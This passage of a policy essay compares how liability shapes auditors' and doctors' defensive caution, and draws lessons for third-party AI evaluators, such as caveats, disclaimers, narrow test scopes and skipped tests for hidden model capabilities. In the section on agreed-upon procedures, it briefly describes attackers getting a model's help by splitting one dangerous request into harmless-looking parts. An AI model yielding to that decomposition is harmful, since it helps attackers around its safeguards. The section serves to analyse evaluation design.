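Auditors have a reason to warn defensively only if the warning helps them if the client later fails. Kaplan and Williams (2013), cited by Hall and colleagues, argued that auditors have an incentive to issue too many going-concern opinions to reduce their liability.

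*Modifying Exposure*, a conference paper, tested whether going-concern warnings protect auditors in cases of fraud. It used the SEC's enforcement releases to identify allegedly fraudulent financial statements, then checked the auditor's report on each. The SEC was less likely to take action against an auditor that had included a going-concern warning.

That result is striking because a going-concern warning is about whether the company will survive, not whether its accounts are false. An auditor that missed the fraud still seems to have fared better if it had published a warning about the company's cash.

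Another possible explanation is that the auditors that warned had also done more careful audits, which gave the SEC less to object to. *Modifying Exposure* also cites research by Reffett suggesting that modifying an opinion may instead increase the auditor's liability when there is fraud. A plaintiff might use the warning in court as proof that the auditor had noticed something wrong and failed to follow it up. Enforcement by a regulator also differs from a lawsuit by investors, who may care more about how much money the auditor has.

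A much milder disclosure may also protect auditors. In *How Management Disclosure and Auditor Disclosure Affect Auditor Liability*, Owens, Saunders and colleagues (2024) ran experiments about a company that failed after its auditor had given no going-concern warning. They measured how much participants blamed the auditor, as a stand-in for liability. Participants blamed the auditor less if its report had discussed the company's survival as a "critical audit matter", a passage describing an especially difficult part of the audit. They blamed the auditor more if the company's managers had disclosed substantial doubt about its survival and the auditor had not.

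This second finding gives an auditor a reason to match whatever caution its client expresses. An AI evaluator could have the same reason if a developer publishes a vague statement that its model might pose serious risks. If the evaluator's report were more reassuring and the model then caused harm, the evaluator would look reckless, even if its test results had supported the report.

A critical audit matter also resembles an AI evaluator's caveats more closely than a going-concern opinion does. A going-concern opinion is conspicuous and can ruin a client, and an auditor who gives one risks losing that client's business. If auditors under legal pressure will still issue more of these opinions, AI evaluators, who lose almost nothing by adding a caveat, will probably add caveats even more readily.

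### Caution that nobody planned

Some of the evidence can be explained without assuming that auditors deliberately weigh a false alarm against a lawsuit. People tend to judge how likely something is by how easily they can remember an example, which psychologists call the availability heuristic. An auditor who has just watched a colleague's client fail may sincerely believe that the next client is in danger.

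Kamath tested this explanation by looking at which auditors reacted most. Within the implicated firm, offices less than 50 kilometres from the failure increased their warnings more than offices farther away did. Auditors with clients in the same industry as the failed company also reacted more strongly. The effect was short-lived, which also fits the explanation, since memories fade. Kamath added that the auditors could also have been protecting themselves.

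Auditors also seem to be influenced by how often other auditors nearby issue warnings. *There's No Place Like Home* found that smaller audit firms were up to 6% more likely to issue a first warning if they were in a state where such warnings had been relatively common the year before. Local economic conditions did not seem to explain the difference. False alarms rose and misses did not fall, so the auditors were probably copying a local norm without learning anything about their clients.

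If the same thing happened in AI evaluation, one evaluator's public disaster could change the tone of every evaluator's reports for a year or so, and evaluators could hedge without realizing it. Rules against deliberate hedging would therefore not help much, but checking reports against later outcomes would, where those outcomes are observable.

Auditors are more likely to warn about a company when its chance of bankruptcy is hard to estimate, even if the best estimate is the same. For example, two companies might each have an estimated 10% chance of failing. The first has good data, and its true figure is almost certainly between 8% and 12%. The second is unusual, and its true figure could be anywhere from 2% to 30%. The auditor is more likely to warn about the second company, and also to charge it a higher fee or resign.

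It is hard to say whether that is defensive, since a reader may well want to know that an estimate is shaky. But auditors give the same going-concern opinion whether they think a company is likely to fail or can't tell how likely it is to fail, and those cases call for different responses. AI evaluators have much less data than auditors do, so a good deal of their caution will come from not knowing how large a risk is, and they can at least say so in the report.

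### When auditors actually improved

However, Temple University's *What happens when auditors are sued?* describes research by Barbara Su and colleagues, which found that auditors in states with a higher risk of litigation produced better audits and better financial information. The auditors' clients also found it easier to borrow.

The borrowing could mean that lenders trust the accounts more, or that they like having a second party to sue if the loan goes bad, which is the insurance that Dye's model describes. The finding on audit quality is harder to dismiss. It doesn't contradict the studies of warnings, though, because liability can make auditors both more thorough and more cautious, as in Liao and Radhakrishnan's model.

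*Federal Judge Ideology* found that auditors charged more where courts were friendlier to investors, and that the increase was larger at smaller firms. Here too, the extra money may have paid partly for more work and partly for the greater risk of a lawsuit.

Who carries the liability may also matter. Temple University (2025) summarises a study of the Audit Interference Rule, which some US states apply and others reject. The rule limits an auditor's ability to defend itself against outsiders' claims by blaming the client's negligence. Using data from 2000 to 2015, the researchers found that companies had to correct their published accounts less often when states rejected the rule, which moved more of the legal responsibility to clients. They suggest that the clients took more care.

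This is an argument for keeping a large share of the liability for AI with the developer, which knows the most about its model. An evaluator can respond to liability by adding caveats to its report, but a developer that is liable for the harm its model causes gains less from caveats.

Requiring auditors to do more work seems to have helped more directly. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, passed after the Enron collapse, called for more extensive audit procedures. Afterwards, going-concern opinions added more useful information to statistical models that predict which distressed companies will go bankrupt. This suggests that auditors got better at detecting likely failures and didn't just issue more warnings. Auditors also came under a great deal of other pressure at the time, so the procedures may not explain all of the improvement.

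Concern for personal reputation may reduce the number of warnings. After US rules required audit firms to disclose the partner in charge of each audit, the Big Four issued fewer going-concern opinions. The partners may have wanted to be known for accuracy more than for caution, but the drop could equally mean that they missed more clients that went on to fail.

The clearest improvement in detection was among auditors who had been sued themselves. In Taiwan, a public investor protection centre sues individual audit partners, among others, for negligence. After such a case, the partners missed significantly fewer companies that were about to go bankrupt, and their false alarms did not change significantly.

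The improvement was mostly among partners whose client in the lawsuit had gone bankrupt. I suspect this matters because those partners learned thoroughly from having to go back over a failure they had overlooked, with lawyers pointing out each sign they should have noticed. An auditor under a general threat of lawsuits learns only that misses are expensive. The investor protection centre may also pick the most serious cases, so partners in smaller disputes might not improve as much.

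Auditors elsewhere mostly responded to the general threat by warning more companies. They caught a few more failures but raised many more false alarms. AI evaluators may never find out what they missed, so they would have trouble learning the way the Taiwanese partners did.

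## Disclaimers and narrow engagements in company audits

A going-concern warning is a judgement about one company, but audit reports also contain standard sentences that hardly vary between companies. These sentences mostly define what the auditor is responsible for and to whom, and auditors have rewritten them in response to court rulings.

### How "certify" left the audit report

Early American auditors wrote as if they were vouching for facts. In a paper on the history of the audit report in *Auditing Symposium VI* (Stettler and Nichols, 1982), Carmichael and Winters quote a typical certificate by Price Waterhouse for a brewery company, which certified that the balance sheet "correctly sets forth the position of the company".

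The legal risk of writing like this became clear in *Ultramares v Touche*. The accountants Touche, Niven had certified the 1923 balance sheet of Fred Stern and Co., a rubber importer. The balance sheet included large sums owed by customers who did not exist. Ultramares relied on the certificate to lend Stern money and lost it when Stern collapsed. New York's highest court ruled in 1931 that Ultramares could not sue the accountants for ordinary negligence, because it had no contract with them. But it could sue if they had been so careless that a jury might infer fraud.

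That July, an editorial in the Journal of Accountancy told accountants to address their reports only to the client, to separate the facts about their work from their opinion, and to stop certifying, because "it is absurd to speak of certifying an opinion." According to Carmichael and Winters, accountants began to follow this advice, and the word "certify" began to disappear.

*Ultramares* helps explain why auditors dropped "certify". They kept the weaker expression "in our opinion", which they had already been using alongside it. Both appeared in a model report that the Federal Reserve published in 1917, in its 1929 revision, and in Touche's certificate for Stern.

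This was partly an honest correction. The 1929 revision had stressed that auditors test samples rather than every transaction, so "certify" already overstated what an audit could deliver.

It is less clear whether auditors also worked harder. In *Public Company Auditing Around the Securities Exchange Act*, Bourveau, Breuer and colleagues (2021) used software to read the annual reports of 1,528 US public companies up to 1940. Audit statements became about 49% longer after 1934, when Congress created the SEC. But the time from the end of a company's financial year to the auditor's signature rose by at most 8%, and the number of certified accountants per public company did not rise above its existing trend.

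Auditors also moved from vouching for a company's financial position to giving an opinion on whether it had followed accounting rules, a change that Bourveau and colleagues think may have lowered the level of assurance. They found that the push to lower readers' expectations grew stronger after *Ultramares*, before a 1933 federal law let investors sue auditors for negligence.

Signature dates are a crude measure of work, since an auditor can do more in the same number of weeks. The accounting profession and the New York Stock Exchange were also standardising reports so that investors could compare them, and fear of lawsuits was only part of the reason. Still, reports became much longer with little sign of extra work, as one would expect if auditors find it cheaper to add words than to do more tests.

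After *Ultramares* the profession mainly changed the wording of its reports, and better testing came after another scandal. In 1938 a huge fraud surfaced at the drug company McKesson & Robbins, and the SEC held hearings on how the auditors had missed it. The profession then required auditors to check with a client's customers how much they owed it, and to watch the client count its stock. The first of these tests might well have exposed Stern's invented customers.

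It did later restrict some kinds of hedging. Auditors used to list their doubts and then give an opinion "subject to the foregoing", which left readers to work out how much of the opinion remained. A 1939 standard prohibited giving an opinion when the doubts were serious enough to undermine it. Some auditors then described their work at length without stating whether it supported an opinion, so a 1947 standard required auditors who had no opinion to say so and explain why. Auditors could still decline to give an opinion when they knew the accounts were wrong, until a 1962 standard required them to report that the accounts were not fairly presented.

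The profession took 23 years to write these three rules, each of which dealt with an evasion that the previous one still allowed. A rule for AI evaluators that banned only vague conclusions could lead to a similar series of evasions and new rules. For instance, an evaluator whose tests showed that a model had crossed a threshold might report that it "could not reach a determination".

### The clause that followed Bannerman

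British auditors seemed safe from most outsiders' claims after *Caparo v Dickman* (1990), in which the House of Lords held that an auditor owes its duty to the shareholders as a body and not to people deciding whether to invest. A Scottish case then unsettled them. ACCA, an accountancy body, gives the background in its guidance *The Use of Disclaimers in Audit Reports*. A company went into receivership in 1998 owing the Royal Bank of Scotland about £13m. The loan agreement had required the company to send the bank its audited accounts. The bank alleged that fraud had distorted those accounts and that the company's auditors, Bannerman Johnstone Maclay, had negligently failed to detect it.

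Mondaq's *Accountants' Liability Briefing* reported that the judge, Lord Macfadyen, refused to strike out the claim in July 2002. The appeal court agreed with him in 2005. The rulings concerned whether the auditors could owe the bank a duty. Auditors could owe one without intending to, if they knew or should have known that the bank would rely on the accounts for a known purpose. But Lord Macfadyen remarked that the auditors could have disclaimed responsibility to the bank once they knew the terms of the loan.

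The large firms acted on this remark within months. In December 2002 the press reported that PricewaterhouseCoopers would add a disclaimer to its standard audit report, according to CMS's *Audit opinion letters to include disclaimer of liability to third parties*. Accountancy Age's *Big Four limit audit liability* reported that Ernst & Young followed, ICAEW published recommended wording in January, and KPMG and Deloitte then confirmed they would add a disclaimer too.

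ICAEW's *The Audit Report and Auditors' Duty of Care to Third Parties* (2018) gives the current wording of the disclaimer, in which auditors state that they "do not accept or assume responsibility to anyone other than the company" and its members as a body. ICAEW recommends putting the same words in the same place in audit reports generally. This makes the auditor's position clear, but it also means the disclaimer reads the same whether the audit was excellent or terrible.

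A court first tested the clause in *Barclays Bank v Grant Thornton* (2015), which Brick Court Chambers (2015) summarised. Barclays had continued to fund a hotel group under a £250m loan facility, and alleged that it had relied on two Grant Thornton reports that failed to uncover fraud by two of the group's employees. The reports came from voluntary audits, separate from the yearly audit that company law requires, and each carried a disclaimer.

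Barclays claimed more than £50m, and Mr Justice Cooke dismissed the claim without a trial. According to O'Grady's law report, he reasoned that both sides were sophisticated commercial parties, that disclaimer clauses were well known, and that Barclays should have expected one. He did not have to decide whether the audits were careless. CMS's *Effect of disclaimer clause in audit report* adds that he thought Grant Thornton could have owed the bank a duty if the clause had not been there.

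This clause removed all of the damages that Barclays could claim and cost almost nothing, whereas the hedge in the earlier worked example removed 80% of the evaluator's expected damages and cost $0.3m. With r at 100%, the formula implies that the threat of a claim by that reader would not make thorough testing financially worthwhile, however large the damages.

An auditor with the clause is still liable to its client, and UK company law makes most attempts to exclude that liability ineffective, so the auditor still has a reason to be careful. The same arrangement would give an AI evaluator much less reason to be careful. A company usually suffers if its auditor misses a fraud, but if an evaluator misses a dangerous capability, most of the harm may fall on strangers. The developer, having got the favourable report it wanted, may not be keen to sue.

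### Whether the clause devalues the audit

ICAEW denies that it does, arguing that auditors follow the same standards with or without the clause, and that the company pays them to report to its members, not to its bank. A lender that wants to rely on the auditor can ask for a separate engagement and agree on the work. This argument is reasonable for a large bank like Barclays, which could afford its own accountants, and an auditor can't sensibly price its liability to readers it has never heard of. The argument is weaker for readers with less money or expertise, and CMS notes that consumers and small businesses may have more room to argue that a disclaimer is unreasonable.

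ACCA took the opposite view and discouraged its members from using the clause as a standard feature. It argued that an auditor who follows the standards shouldn't need the clause, and that blanket disclaimers could devalue the report in many readers' eyes when auditors needed to win back investors' confidence. It also pointed out that the SEC prohibits such clauses in audit reports filed with it.

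That last claim is too optimistic. *The Litigator's Lens* (Peecher and Zhou, 2025) draws on interviews with 39 lawyers, trial consultants and expert witnesses, who averaged 31 years of experience in audit litigation. It concludes that even a spotless audit does not prevent a lawsuit. Plaintiffs' lawyers keep the case simple and emotional, arguing that the company lost millions and the auditor should have caught the problem. The defence has to teach the jury how auditing works, and may fail.

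ICAEW's argument also has a gap, because the standards set only a minimum. An auditor who disclaims liability to lenders has less reason to exceed that minimum, or to meet it when nobody is checking the work.

It is uncertain how much liability the disclaimer removes. ACCA asked its insurance brokers, who expected the new wording to have no direct effect on the cost of auditors' liability insurance. If insurers had expected the disclaimer to prevent many large payouts, they would presumably have charged less. But ACCA's guidance does not mention the Barclays ruling, which gave insurers better grounds for a discount.

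### Contact with readers can undo a disclaimer

*Amathus Drinks v EAGK* showed in 2023 that the clause has limits. The disputed work included a certificate that the parties used to calculate the final price of a company. The auditors relied on the Barclays ruling, but according to Addleshaw Goddard's *Disclaimers unconquerable defence against third party claims*, the court gave most weight to a difference in the parties' dealings. Grant Thornton and Barclays had never communicated directly, whereas the auditors in *Amathus* had a "continuing and direct commercial relationship" with the people suing them.

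In April 2026 ICAEW applied this lesson to going-concern reviews. UK auditors must consider whether a company can keep going for at least 12 months after it approves its accounts. Regulators, trade bodies and others have started asking for 15 months or more, often through the company. If the company's managers look further ahead, the auditor has to cover the same period and do more work on less reliable forecasts.

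ICAEW's *Going concern assessment extension requests* (2026) warns that an auditor who agrees to a third party's request for a longer assessment may owe that party a duty, despite any disclaimer. The risk is greater if the third party also specifies wording for the report. ICAEW suggests that auditors consult lawyers, consider a separate engagement with the third party, or add a sentence explaining that uncertainty grows as the assessment period gets longer. If nothing else works, they may have to withdraw from the audit.

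Some of this advice could improve the information readers get. A regulator with its own engagement can ask the question it cares about and knows it is entitled to rely on the answer. By contrast, the sentence about uncertainty is true of any forecast and gives readers no information about the company. Healey and Smith (2026), in *Auditors face liability risk in longer going concern reviews*, suggest asking whether the third party needs a longer assessment at all or only wants a broader view of the company's resilience. Asking this protects the auditor, but it might also save everyone some pointless work.

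The law gives auditors a reason not to learn who will read a report or what decision depends on it. That knowledge can help them make the report more useful, but it also weakens the report's disclaimer. An AI evaluator would face the same tradeoff if a government agency or an insurer asked for a briefing on its findings. Answering questions for an afternoon would probably help the agency or insurer more than another ten pages of report, but a cautious lawyer might advise against it.

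### Agreeing to do less

An auditor can also limit its liability before the work begins. In the early days of American auditing, audits were voluntary, so clients decided how much work they wanted, and auditors restricted the wording of their reports to match. AI evaluation is in a similar position today.

Accountants now sell several kinds of narrow engagement. Limited assurance involves fewer tests than a full audit and gives a weaker conclusion. Agreed-upon procedures give no overall conclusion at all. The client, sometimes together with the intended reader, agrees on a list of checks, and the accountant carries them out and reports each result. A bank might ask for a comparison of 50 invoices with delivery records and learn that 48 matched and two had no record. The bank would then have to judge for itself whether the company's other 9,950 invoices are genuine.

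When a company sells shares or bonds, the accountant often writes a comfort letter to the banks managing the sale. In it, the accountant lists some limited checks on recent figures and states that it noticed nothing to suggest the figures needed significant changes. The banks want the letter partly because it helps them show that they took care if investors later sue them. Such a letter limits the accountant's own responsibility and gives investors little new information.

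These engagements are not inherently defensive. Listing procedures and results can be more honest than giving an opinion, because readers can see exactly what the accountant did and don't have to trust a general phrase. It also leaves less room for hedging, since a result such as "48 of 50" is hard to make vague.

The weakness is that the accountant is not responsible for whether the checks were the right ones. Suppose a developer chooses 200 dangerous prompts and an evaluator correctly reports that the model refused 197 of them. If attackers later get the model's help by splitting one dangerous request into twenty harmless-looking ones, the report was still accurate and the evaluator still did everything its contract required.

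Peecher and Zhou advise auditors to state clearly in the contract what they will not do, and to write their working papers in language a layperson could follow, in case of a lawsuit. They also advise doing more than the standards require to avoid errors. Auditors probably adopt the advice on contracts and working papers first, because it is cheaper to follow.

### Turning clients away

An auditor that can't make a client safe enough by contract can leave. In *Client Conservatism and Auditor-Client Contracting*, DeFond, Lim and Zang (2016) used US data from 2000 to 2010 to study which clients auditors leave. They ranked companies by how conservative their accounting was, meaning how much more evidence a company required to record a gain than to record a loss. Conservative accounts are safer for an auditor because investors rarely sue over understated profits.

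Auditors were less likely to resign from conservative clients. Moving from the least conservative tenth of companies to the most conservative tenth lowered the probability of resignation by 21% on one measure of conservatism and 11% on another. The same move lowered audit fees by 29% and 10%, respectively. Conservative clients also received fewer going-concern warnings, and their auditors faced fewer lawsuits.

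Conservative companies may simply be easier to audit, since they tend to have better internal controls and more independent boards. DeFond and colleagues tried to separate the explanations statistically. They found that the chance of errors in the accounts mattered directly, and that the auditor's own exposure also mattered. Within that exposure, the risk of a lawsuit mattered more than the risk that the client would later have to correct its accounts.

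This shows that auditors treat resignation as one way of managing risk, alongside higher fees and more warnings. The study compared clients, not legal rules, so it does not show how many more auditors would resign if damages rose. As in the study of federal judges, the fees could reflect either extra work or legal risk.

A public company that loses its auditor has to find another, possibly a smaller firm with less to lose in court. In the UK, the departing auditor may also have to file a statement of the circumstances with the company, the public register and the audit authority. Investors therefore have a chance to notice. An AI evaluator can turn down a developer without anyone else finding out, and a developer with no legal duty to hire an evaluator can go without one.

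### Auditors can get more blame for having looked

Auditors lose some fees when they resign or narrow a contract, but they save money when they don't investigate a particular danger. Skipping the investigation is even more tempting if people later hold the search against the auditor.

Andrew Reffett studied this problem in his dissertation, *Can Identifying and Investigating Fraud Risks Increase Auditors' Liability* (Reffett, 2007), and published the research in 2010. Participants judged an auditor that had failed to detect a fraud. Some read that the auditor had identified that fraud as a risk and investigated it, while the others read that it had done neither. Participants were more likely to hold the auditor liable if it had identified and investigated the risk.

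So the auditor that did more work fared worse. A likely reason is that people can easily imagine an auditor succeeding when it was already looking in the right place. A lawyer can also show the jury the auditor's memo naming the fraud, which makes it hard to argue that nobody could have foreseen it.

How much the incentive to test thoroughly weakens depends on how much the extra work finds. In the earlier example, thorough testing lowers the share of dangers missed from 60% to 20%, and half of all misses lead to damages. Suppose instead that three-quarters of misses after thorough testing lead to damages, because the evaluator's files show that it had the danger in mind. Expected damages with thorough testing then rise from 0.01D to 0.015D. Thorough testing can still pay, but the level of damages at which it does so rises from $25m to about $33m.

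Now take a narrower test, aimed at a danger that is very hard to find, which lowers the share of missed dangers only from 60% to 50%. If running it raises the chance of paying for a miss from 50% to more than 60%, the evaluator's expected damages go up. It would be better off without the test even if the test were free. In general, extra work reduces expected damages only if

t × q₁ < b × q₀,

where b and t are the shares of dangers missed without and with the extra work, and q₀ and q₁ are the chances of paying for a miss in each case. The condition is most likely to fail for tests that rarely succeed. Checking whether a model is hiding its abilities may be a test of that kind, and evaluators are among the few outsiders in a position to run it.

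Reffett's result is limited because participants assigned blame in a written case, whereas a real trial includes experts who can explain what a careful auditor does. US auditing standards also require audit teams to identify fraud risks and adapt their procedures to them, so an auditor who omits an obvious risk to keep it off the record gives the other side an easy argument. AI evaluators have no equally settled standard, so omitting a danger would be safer for them than for auditors.

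The experiment also changed two things at once. Auditors in the first version had both named the risk and investigated it, and either could have caused the extra blame. A follow-up, *The Relative Effects of Identifying Versus Investigating Fraud Risks on Evaluators' Assessments*, was designed to separate the two effects. If naming the risk causes the blame, auditors have a reason to list fewer risks, but no reason to avoid investigating the ones they list. If investigating causes it, they have a reason not to investigate, even when their list is complete.

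High liability may also make risks harder to judge. In laboratory experiments by Bloomfield, people acting as auditors had particular trouble assessing the risk of fraud when they faced high liability for missing it and the client had strong internal controls. Economic models often assume that auditors estimate this risk correctly and then choose how hard to work, so the models may predict behaviour poorly in these conditions.

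### Which disclosures protect the auditor

If looking for problems can increase blame, describing that work in the report might too, or it might at least earn the auditor some credit for effort. In *Effect of audit report disclosure on auditor litigation risk*, Mong and Roebuck (2005) compared adding a paragraph that drew attention to doubts about the company's survival with adding a description of the auditor's work. The participants, 69 advanced law students and 18 practitioners who worked on company liquidations, considered whether to take legal action against the auditor.

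The warning paragraph made participants less inclined to sue. The description of the work made no significant difference, although participants, especially the liquidators, called it an important factor in their decision.

This study was small and used hypothetical lawsuits. A larger study, or one that described the audit work differently, might have found that the description had some effect. But taken at face value, the result gives auditors a reason to spend their effort on warnings, because they can add a paragraph expressing doubt in an afternoon and it protects them more than an account of several weeks of careful testing.

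It fits the experiments by Owens and colleagues on critical audit matters, but seems to conflict with Reffett's result.

The findings are compatible if people care about whether the auditor warned them. A published caveat makes investors aware of a danger and leaves them partly responsible for what they do next. An investigation that stays in the auditor's files gives them no warning, and it is later evidence that the auditor had considered a danger investors had not heard of. No single experiment here tested this explanation. If it is right, an AI evaluator that looks for a danger and finds nothing would be safer publishing what it looked for and what its tests could not rule out. That would also be more useful to readers than silence.

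Caveats might still make audits worse. Suppose an auditor doubts a client's valuation of its property. Pressing for a lower figure means arguing with the client and perhaps losing it. If the auditor will warn readers in the report that property values are uncertain, accepting the client's figure may feel less serious. ACCA saw a similar danger in disclaimers and told its members not to use them to avoid a contentious issue. An auditor who has good reason to think the accounts are wrong should qualify the report or, if necessary, resign.

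## Doctors and screening tests under the threat of lawsuits

Doctors who fear a lawsuit often order another test, which may find something, whereas an auditor with the same fear can just add a paragraph to the report. Medicine is therefore a good place to look for evidence that liability improves detection. American medicine also allows an unusual comparison, because one large group of patients cannot sue their doctors.

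### Extra tests and avoided risks

Defensive medicine is care that doctors give or withhold mainly to protect themselves from lawsuits. *The Ecology of Defensive Medicine and Malpractice Litigation* distinguishes a positive form, in which doctors order extra tests or procedures, from a negative form, in which they refuse to perform risky ones. For example, a doctor practises the positive form by sending every patient with a headache for a brain scan, and a surgeon practises the negative form by turning away frail patients because they might die during the operation. An auditor who resigns from a client with aggressive accounts is doing something similar to the surgeon.

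Extra tests are harder to judge than refusals. Scanning 2,000 patients with headaches may find one tumour, whatever the doctors' motive for ordering the scans. But if the scans also find 100 harmless spots that need follow-up, patients may be worse off overall.

Many doctors admit to testing defensively. In a national survey of neurosurgeons, *Malpractice Liability and Defensive Medicine*, 72% of respondents reported ordering scans solely for defensive purposes, 67% ordering laboratory tests and 66% consulting other doctors. These figures probably shouldn't be taken at face value, because doctors' organisations have long campaigned for limits on lawsuits, and a doctor may not know how much of a habit comes from the threat of lawsuits.

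The survey also points to a problem for any profession that courts judge by its usual practice. Neurosurgeons could once rely on a patient's history and a physical examination to decide who needed a scan for back pain. As more of them order the scan to protect themselves, scanning becomes normal, and a doctor who skips it looks careless. Caveats in AI evaluators' reports could become standard in the same way.

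*Association of physician malpractice claims rates with admissions for low-risk chest pain* examines what doctors did rather than what they reported. Between 2008 and 2017, emergency departments admitted more patients with low-risk chest pain in states and years with higher rates of malpractice claims. But claims and admissions both fell over the decade, and hospitals may have cut admissions for unrelated reasons, such as pressure to save money.

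### Patients who cannot sue

The US Military Health System insures service members and their families. It treats some of them in hospitals on military bases and pays civilian hospitals to treat others. Active-duty patients whom military doctors treat on a base cannot sue for negligence, but other patients can:

| Patient | Treated on a base | Treated at a civilian hospital |
|---|---|---|
| On active duty | Cannot sue | Can sue |
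| Not on active duty | Can sue | Can sue |

Frakes and Gruber (2019), in *Defensive Medicine*, used this rule to estimate how doctors behave without any threat of a lawsuit. Soldiers' care on and off base may differ partly because military and civilian hospitals differ in other ways. Patients who are not on active duty can sue in both places, so any gap in their care reflects those other differences. Suppose, with invented figures, that a hospital stay costs 8% less on base for soldiers and 3% less for everyone else. Immunity would account for the remaining 5 percentage points.

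Patients may also choose a hospital according to how ill they are. Frakes and Gruber therefore used the closures of 15 base hospitals during the period. A closure pushes people toward civilian hospitals for reasons unrelated to their health, and it gives some active-duty patients a right to sue that they would not have had on base.

Both methods gave similar results. According to the National Bureau of Economic Research's summary, *Medical Spending Is Higher When Doctors Can Be Sued* (2018), the records covered nearly 12 million people between 2003 and 2013. Immunity lowered spending on hospital care by about 5%. Most of the defensive behaviour was in diagnosis, where patients who could not sue received 22% less testing.

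The 5% is approximate. Frakes and Gruber try other samples and methods in their appendix, and most of the estimates for intensity of treatment lie between about 2% and 7%, though some that include children and older patients exceed 10%. The effect also appears when they compare patients of the same doctor, so it can't all come from cautious doctors choosing to work off base.

Their finding that immunity did no measurable harm is less certain. They examined outcomes including deaths and hospital readmissions, and found no sign that patients who could not sue fared worse. But only 0.47% of patients in the sample died within 90 days, and 0.84% within a year. A 5% increase in deaths within 90 days would mean roughly one extra death for every 4,300 patients, which would be very hard to detect.

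A rough calculation shows how hard it would be to detect a small increase in deaths. The appendix covers about 2.45 million hospital stays. If patients on active duty and other patients both split evenly between base and civilian hospitals, a simple comparison of the four groups would have a margin of error of about plus or minus 7% or 8% of the death rate, so it could easily miss a 5% increase. A comparison based on the closures would be much less precise, because each closure moved only about 10 to 13 patients in every 100 away from military hospitals.

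Deaths and readmissions are also crude measures of diagnosis. A young soldier with an undetected cancer might survive the year but suffer much later from the delayed diagnosis. These outcomes don't measure how many illnesses the extra tests found or how many false alarms they caused, so they can't show whether doctors detected illness better in patients who could sue.

The NBER summary adds two reasons why other doctors might respond differently. Military doctors are more likely to receive a salary, and active-duty patients are healthier than the general population. A test is less likely to find disease in a healthy 25-year-old than in a 70-year-old, so the extra testing might do more good among other patients.

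Still, doctors who could face a lawsuit did investigate more, which is what supporters of liability want from certifiers. One likely reason is that an insurer or the government usually pays for the test, and a doctor who is paid per procedure may earn money from it. In the earlier worked example, the evaluator itself had to pay for thorough testing. If the developer paid separately for each extra week of testing, the evaluator's incentives would be closer to the doctor's, but some of the extra weeks would probably be wasteful too.

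### Fewer caesareans

In *Defensive Medicine and Obstetric Practices*, Frakes and Gruber (2020) then applied the same approach to childbirth. They found that doctors performed more caesareans when patients could not sue, again with no measurable harm to patients. Many people expect the opposite, because they assume that doctors who fear lawsuits will operate at the first sign of trouble.

The difference was small, about 4% according to MIT News' *Moving beyond "defensive medicine"*, based on 1,016,606 births in military families over ten years. If doctors would otherwise perform 25 caesareans in every 100 births, for example, immunity would raise that to 26. The study used hospital closures and also compared births by the same mother, which controls for any lasting differences between women who give birth on base and those who don't.

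Gruber's explanation is that liability can discourage treatment when doctors worry about harm that they cause by acting. An unnecessary scan seldom injures anyone, but a caesarean is major surgery, and a patient who suffers a complication can blame the decision to operate. Gruber added that this caution may be useful. Doctors effectively earn more from caesareans, so fear of a lawsuit may offset a financial incentive to perform too many. (That argument fits civilian hospitals better than bases, where more doctors are on salaries.)

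An AI evaluator might likewise be slower to warn if it feared a developer's lawsuit over a false alarm more than a victim's lawsuit over a missed danger.

### Mammograms in the United States and Britain

Reading scans resembles AI evaluation more than surgery does. A radiologist looks for a danger that is usually absent, in an image that may be hard to interpret, and decides whether to raise an alarm. Researchers can also later check mammogram readings against records of who developed cancer.

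Radiologists raise the alarm in breast screening by recalling the woman for more tests. According to *Subsequent mammography reduces recall and increases breast cancer detection*, they do this when images are inconclusive as well as when they look abnormal. A recall can therefore mean much the same as an evaluator's "we cannot rule it out", except that more tests follow a recall and usually settle the matter.

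The law gives American radiologists good reason to recall patients freely for more tests. *Malpractice in Radiology* describes US research that found diagnostic errors, mainly failures to diagnose, were the most common cause of lawsuits against radiologists, at about 15 claims a year per 1,000 radiologists. Breast images led to more of these claims than images of any other part of the body. A healthy woman recalled for more tests may have a frightening fortnight and perhaps a biopsy, but she has much less to sue over than a woman whose cancer the radiologist missed.

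Rebecca Smith-Bindman, a radiologist at the University of California, San Francisco, led a comparison of 5.5 million mammograms from the US and the UK. UCSF's *US doctors perform more than twice as many surgical biopsies* (2003) reports that American doctors recalled women about twice as often as British doctors and performed two to three times as many open surgical biopsies, but detected cancer at similar rates. The researchers projected that over ten years of screening, 40–50% of American women would have at least one false alarm, compared with 15% of women in England.

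Tanner, reporting on the study for CBS News, wrote that one large US programme recalled 14.4% of women aged 50 to 54 having their first mammogram, and the British programme recalled 7.6%. If both programmes found six cancers per 1,000 women (an invented figure), the US programme would have caused 138 false alarms per 1,000 women and the British one 70. About 4% of the women recalled in the US programme would have had cancer, compared with 8% in the British one.

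Defensive reporting may explain some of the extra alarms, but a lower cut-off alone doesn't fit the figures very well, because it should catch at least a few more cancers. British radiologists detected cancers at a similar rate with half the recalls, which suggests that they were also better at telling cancers from harmless shadows.

British radiologists had far more practice than American ones. They had to read at least 5,000 mammograms a year, while American doctors needed only 480 to meet their quality standard. On average the British read five to seven times as many. The National Health Service also set targets for high detection and low recall, scrutinized doctors more closely if they fell below a minimum standard, and trained specialists in which findings warranted recalling a woman. American rules required facilities to meet quality standards but did not mandate specific guidelines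 for interpreting the images.

UCSF credited the British results to this central quality improvement programme. The researchers also speculated that lawsuits might be a factor. A comparison of two countries can't separate the effect of liability from those of practice, targets and training, because all of these differ between the countries.

The similar detection rates may also overstate how well British radiologists perform. The NHS invites women for screening every three years, and many American women go more often. A longer gap gives more cancers time to develop before the next mammogram, so British radiologists could find as many cancers per 1,000 women as American radiologists do and still miss a larger share.

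AuntMinnieEurope's *Study finds higher breast recall rates in US vs Denmark* describes a similar gap. US programmes recalled 17.6% of women at their first screening, compared with 3–4% in two Danish programmes, though women in both countries were about equally likely to have a symptomless cancer detected. The Danish figures make it less likely that Britain's low recall rate is a fluke. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of lawsuits, because Danish screening may differ from American screening in many of the same ways that British screening does.

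The British targets are close to what Boritz and Zhang proposed for auditors, because a radiologist cannot look good by recalling everyone when managers track both recalls and cancers found.

### Worried radiologists did not recall more women

Comparing radiologists within one country should better show the effect of fear of lawsuits, since they work under more similar rules. Joann Elmore and colleagues surveyed American radiologists who read mammograms and compared their answers with how often they recalled women. *Concerns about medical malpractice suits may lead to more diagnostic mammograms*, a US government summary of their 2005 article, reports that 124 radiologists responded. About half had faced a malpractice claim, and 15% had faced one related to mammography.

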